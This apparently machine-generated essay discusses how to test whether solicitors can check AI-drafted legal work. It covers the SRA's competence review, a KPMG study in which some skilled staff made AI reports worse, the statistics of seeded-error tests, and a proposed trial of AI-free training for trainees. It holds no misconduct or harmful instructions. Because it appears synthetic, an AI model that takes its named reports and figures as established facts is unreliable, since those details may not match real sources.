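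The SRA is revising its statement of solicitor competence. Its proposals would have solicitors check AI's output against primary sources and would add a section on supervision, according to Legal Futures' *Ethics, AI, wellbeing and supervision to the fore in competence review* (2026). The consultation closed on 3 December 2026, and the SRA expects to publish final versions in April 2027. The SQE tests candidates against the statement, so it could start to test whether they can check AI's output. In New Law Journal's *AI skills gap exposed in solicitor exams*, Alan Ma of Birmingham City University criticises the SQE for not testing risks such as fabricated authority. Checking the AI's references against primary sources can expose fabricated authority, but it won't reveal a case the AI has left out.

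Firms may have little reason to go further. In Legal Futures' *SRA supervision and AI* (2026), Eleonora Dimitrova predicts that the SRA will look mainly at documented controls, such as why a firm chose a system and what risks it identified, and much less at whether somebody checked a particular output. If she is right, firms will put more effort into writing policies than into measuring their lawyers. Legal Futures' *The AI competence test every junior solicitor should pass* (2026) describes one of the incidents at Pinsent Masons, which a policy requiring review would not have prevented. A junior solicitor used AI to help draft misleading letters to the High Court, and other lawyers reviewed the letters but missed the problem.

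Regulators could check lawyers' work directly. Legal Futures reported that around 2020 the Legal Services Consumer Panel, which represents clients' interests, called for spot checks on lawyers' cases or mystery shopping.

### Skilled people who made AI's work worse

A study of accountants and consultants suggests that a test should count unnecessary corrections as well as missed errors. KPMG and the University of Texas at Austin studied 523 of KPMG's American staff, who had all been at the firm for less than 18 months, and published the results in July 2026.

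According to KPMG's *AI is redefining career success. Empower your talent to thrive*, experienced managers wrote tasks that resembled the staff's usual work, such as analysing financial information, identifying risks and recommending what to do. An AI agent first did each task alone. The researchers then compared its report with the one each person produced using the same agent. They also measured everyone's critical thinking, knowledge of the field and AI literacy. They used the record of each session to assess how well people planned the task, monitored the AI and combined its output with their own judgement.

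McCombs School of Business' *Shaping Early-Career Success in the Age of AI* gives the results.

| Result compared with AI alone | Share of staff | Measured skills | How they worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 50.1% | Higher | Framed the problem, applied knowledge of the field, refined the report over several rounds |
| About the same | 25.8% | Lowest | Accepted the AI's output with little scrutiny |
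| Worse | 24.1% | Higher | Challenged the output, but often on irrelevant points |

The people who made the AI's work worse scored as well on critical thinking and knowledge of the field as those who improved it, which casts some doubt on the idea that unaided skill makes a good supervisor. They didn't suffer from automation bias either, because they did challenge the AI, but about the wrong things.

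Skill still seems to have mattered, since the group with the lowest scores added almost nothing. Across the two higher-scoring groups, about two thirds of people beat the AI and a third did worse than it. Perhaps skill gave people the confidence to depart from the AI's answer but didn't ensure that they were right to do so. If so, lawyers who have trained without AI would need further practice in deciding which of its points to challenge.

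There are several reasons to be cautious about this result. KPMG had already selected these people, so they probably differed little in ability, and a skill can matter a lot without separating people who all have plenty of it. Some of the split could be luck, because two equally good reports can get different marks. The researchers also assessed how people worked from the same sessions that produced the reports, so it isn't surprising that good sessions went with good reports. Finally, KPMG has a commercial interest in concluding that firms can coach people to use AI better, because it sells advice on AI workforces. KPMG's *Shaping Early-Career Success in the Age of AI* (2026) announces a training programme alongside the results.

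The study's findings may not apply to law. Fields and Hardwick caution that it covered neither lawyers nor senior professionals. KPMG's staff directed the AI from the start, whereas a supervising partner often receives a finished draft and has to find what is wrong with it. A partner with 20 years' experience may also be better than a new recruit at spotting irrelevant points. Most importantly for Lord Sales's proposal, the study didn't test training without AI. The researchers measured skills that such training might improve, but didn't assign anyone to it.

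### Finding errors without raising false alarms

In a seeded-error test, someone plants known mistakes in documents to see how many a checker finds. Suppose a firm takes 200 short notes written by AI, has experienced lawyers confirm that they are sound, and then plants an error in 20 of them. A lawyer checks all 200, finds 15 of the 20 errors, and wrongly flags 18 of the 180 sound notes.

detection rate = 15 ÷ 20 = 75%

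false alarm rate = 18 ÷ 180 = 10%

Both numbers are necessary because a lawyer could find every error by flagging every note, or avoid all false alarms by flagging none.

The 75% figure is very imprecise because it is based on only 20 errors. The 95% interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result, runs from about 51% to 91%. The lawyer might catch nine in ten errors or miss nearly half of them.

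A test with 20 planted errors is a poor way to license individual lawyers. If the pass mark were 16, about 41% of lawyers who catch 75% of errors on average would pass by luck, and about 17% of those who catch 85% would fail. To measure one lawyer's detection rate to within ten percentage points either way, the firm would need about 72 planted errors. If one note in ten contained an error, the lawyer would have to check 720 notes, which would take 120 hours at ten minutes each.

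The test also doesn't directly show how useful the lawyer's flags will be at work, where errors may be much rarer. Suppose the firm's AI produces 1,000 notes, 20 of which contain a real error, and the lawyer checks them as accurately as in the test.

| | Test | Ordinary work |
|---|---|---|
| Notes checked | 200 | 1,000 |
| Notes with an error | 20 | 20 |
| Errors found | 15 | 15 |
| Errors missed | 5 | 5 |
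| Sound notes wrongly flagged | 18 | 98 |
| Total flags | 33 | 113 |
| Share of flags that are false | 55% | 87% |

Five errors slip through, and 98 of the 113 flags are false. The lawyer's ability hasn't changed, but there are now 980 sound notes to be wrong about instead of 180. The general formula is:

share of flags that are genuine = pd ÷ (pd + (1 − p)f)

Here p is the share of notes with an error, d is the detection rate and f is the false alarm rate. If AI improved until only two notes in 1,000 had an error, about one flag in 68 would mark a real error. After dozens of false alarms in a row, most people would start flagging fewer notes.

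If each flag takes half an hour to settle, the lawyer in the table spends about 57 hours on them, including 49 on notes with nothing wrong. A firm that allows time only for reading the notes will run out of it, and the lawyer will probably then look into fewer flags.

The small sample also makes the number of missed errors uncertain. If the true detection rate is between 51% and 91%, the lawyer would miss between about two and ten of the 20. A managing partner who reads "75%" would expect the lawyer to miss five, but the number could be about twice that.

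Flagging a correct paragraph as wrong does little harm beyond the lost time if the lawyer looks the point up and leaves the note alone. It does more harm if she rewrites the paragraph, as some of KPMG's staff seem to have done. The firm should therefore compare the final notes with the originals and count how many she corrected and how many she made worse.

The test should also report results separately for each kind of error, from a case that doesn't exist to an argument that misses the client's best point. A program can find fake cases, so a lawyer who catches only those adds very little. But reporting results separately requires a test with even more errors. If it has only four missing authorities and the lawyer spots them all, the lawyer's true detection rate for such errors could plausibly be as low as 40%.

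Gleb Tsipursky proposes a much shorter exercise in a guest post for Legal Futures. A junior solicitor spends about half an hour on an AI-assisted memo that contains a sound point of law, a plausible but unsupported claim and a real ambiguity. The junior corrects the memo and explains the changes. An assessor separately scores source verification, legal reasoning and escalation, which means recognising that the answer is uncertain and asking a supervisor before giving an assurance.

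The explanation shows whether the junior found the unsupported claim by understanding it or by guessing. It also tests whether the junior knows when to stop, which a count of errors doesn't measure. But the memo contains only one false claim, so a junior who catches half of such claims will pass that part half the time. This makes Tsipursky's exercise better for teaching than for measuring one person. A firm that gave each of 30 juniors a new memo every month would have 360 attempts in a year, enough to tell whether the group was improving if the memos stayed equally hard.

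### A trial of the training itself

A seeded-error test can show how well lawyers check AI's work, but not whether training without AI made them better at it. A trial of Lord Sales's proposal has to vary both whether people have AI while learning, as the Minnesota trial did, and whether they have it while checking, as the default-judgment trial did.

1. Several firms recruit trainees for the trial and give each of them a seeded-error test at the start.
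2. The researchers randomly assign half of them to spend six months reading, researching and drafting without AI. The other half do the same tasks with AI. Everyone then uses AI in the way their firm normally does.
3. At the end of the six months, each trainee checks one set of AI-written notes with an AI assistant and another set without it, in random order.
4. A year later they do this again, with new notes on areas of law that neither group has studied.
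5. The assistant also checks every set of notes alone.

Both groups must get the same number of hours of feedback from senior lawyers. Otherwise the AI-free group might do better because partners read its drafts more closely, a benefit firms could get without taking AI away. The two groups should also spend the same total time on training. If trainees with AI finish sooner, they should take on more tasks, as they would in a firm.

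The test after six months would show what the trainees had learned. The test a year later matters more, because both groups will have used AI every day in between, and any advantage from the AI-free period may have faded. The most important measure is the detection rate when trainees have the assistant, since that is how lawyers will normally check AI's work. The researchers should commit to that measure in advance and report false alarms alongside it.

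| Result a year later for the AI-free group, if its false alarms are no higher | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Finds more errors with and without the assistant | Lord Sales is right that training without AI makes better supervisors |
| Finds more errors only without the assistant | The training preserves independence, which may justify it for judges, but does little for everyday supervision |
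| Finds about the same number in both conditions | Firms should spend the money on senior lawyers' comments and let trainees use AI |
| Finds fewer errors with the assistant | Six months away from AI cost trainees useful practice with it |

Having the assistant check the notes alone tests Richard Susskind's objection. If the assistant does better alone than either group of trainees does with its help, these trainees are not making the work more accurate, and the case for having them check the work would rest on accountability or legitimacy.

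The trial would need about 240 trainees to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point advantage. This assumes that the average detection rate is about 75%, that trainees' true rates typically differ from the average by about ten points, and that each set of notes contains 20 errors. No single firm recruits 240 trainees in a year, but that is under a tenth of the places at the 109 firms on Legal Cheek's list. Detecting a ten-point advantage would take only about 60 trainees, which one large firm could supply.

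In the example of 1,000 notes, even a five-point gain means that one more client gets the right answer. A trial of 60 trainees would probably miss a gain that small, so if it showed no difference, firms would be wrong to conclude that AI-free training had failed.

With 100 notes in each set and ten minutes for each note, the two later rounds would take each trainee about 67 hours. If training began in September 2027, the final results would arrive in spring 2029. The researchers would have to keep testing trainees who changed firms, because a group can appear to improve if its weakest members leave. They should also keep everyone in their original group for the analysis, including AI-free trainees whose logs show that they used a chatbot, because dropping them would leave only the most disciplined members of the AI-free group.

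### What could make the results misleading

If most of the planted errors are fake cases, both groups will find nearly all of them by looking each case up, and the training will appear to make no difference even if it does make one. The errors should come from real AI drafts, and several experienced lawyers should agree that each one is an error. By the second round, the researchers would need errors from newer models, because a trainee who has learned to spot the mistakes AI made in 2027 may miss the ones it makes in 2029.

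Lawyers who know about the test will read more carefully than they normally would. They will also expect to find errors, whereas at work errors may be rare enough for their attention to slip. The trial above adds to this problem because a fifth of its notes contain errors, so its detection rates would probably be higher than in practice. The comparison between the groups could still be fair, unless one group relaxes more than the other when nobody is watching.

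A firm could get closer to real conditions by planting occasional errors in ordinary work, much as airport security adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. The firm would tell its lawyers that this happens, but not when. It would need a system that removes the error as soon as the lawyer signs off the note and before anyone can send it, because a planted case that reached a court would be worse than most of the mistakes the test could prevent.

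Every trainee in the trial should also read the same description of the AI tool, because the wording can affect how well they check its work. In a randomised experiment by the consultancy BCG, people who heard AI described as an employee found fewer errors and shifted blame for mistakes onto it, according to the software vendor Rework. BCG's research covered more than 1,200 human resources and finance professionals in the United States, Canada and the European Union. Fortune (2026) reports that people felt able to transfer accountability to the technology. If one firm calls its tool "your AI colleague" and another calls it "the drafting software", their lawyers' scores may differ for reasons unrelated to training.

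The answer key can also be wrong. The firm's experienced lawyers may have missed an error in a note they believed was sound, and a trainee who correctly flags it will lose marks. Someone should therefore recheck every false alarm. If three of the 18 false alarms in the earlier example turned out to be real errors, the lawyer would have found 18 of 23 errors, or 78%, and her false alarm rate would fall to 8.5%.
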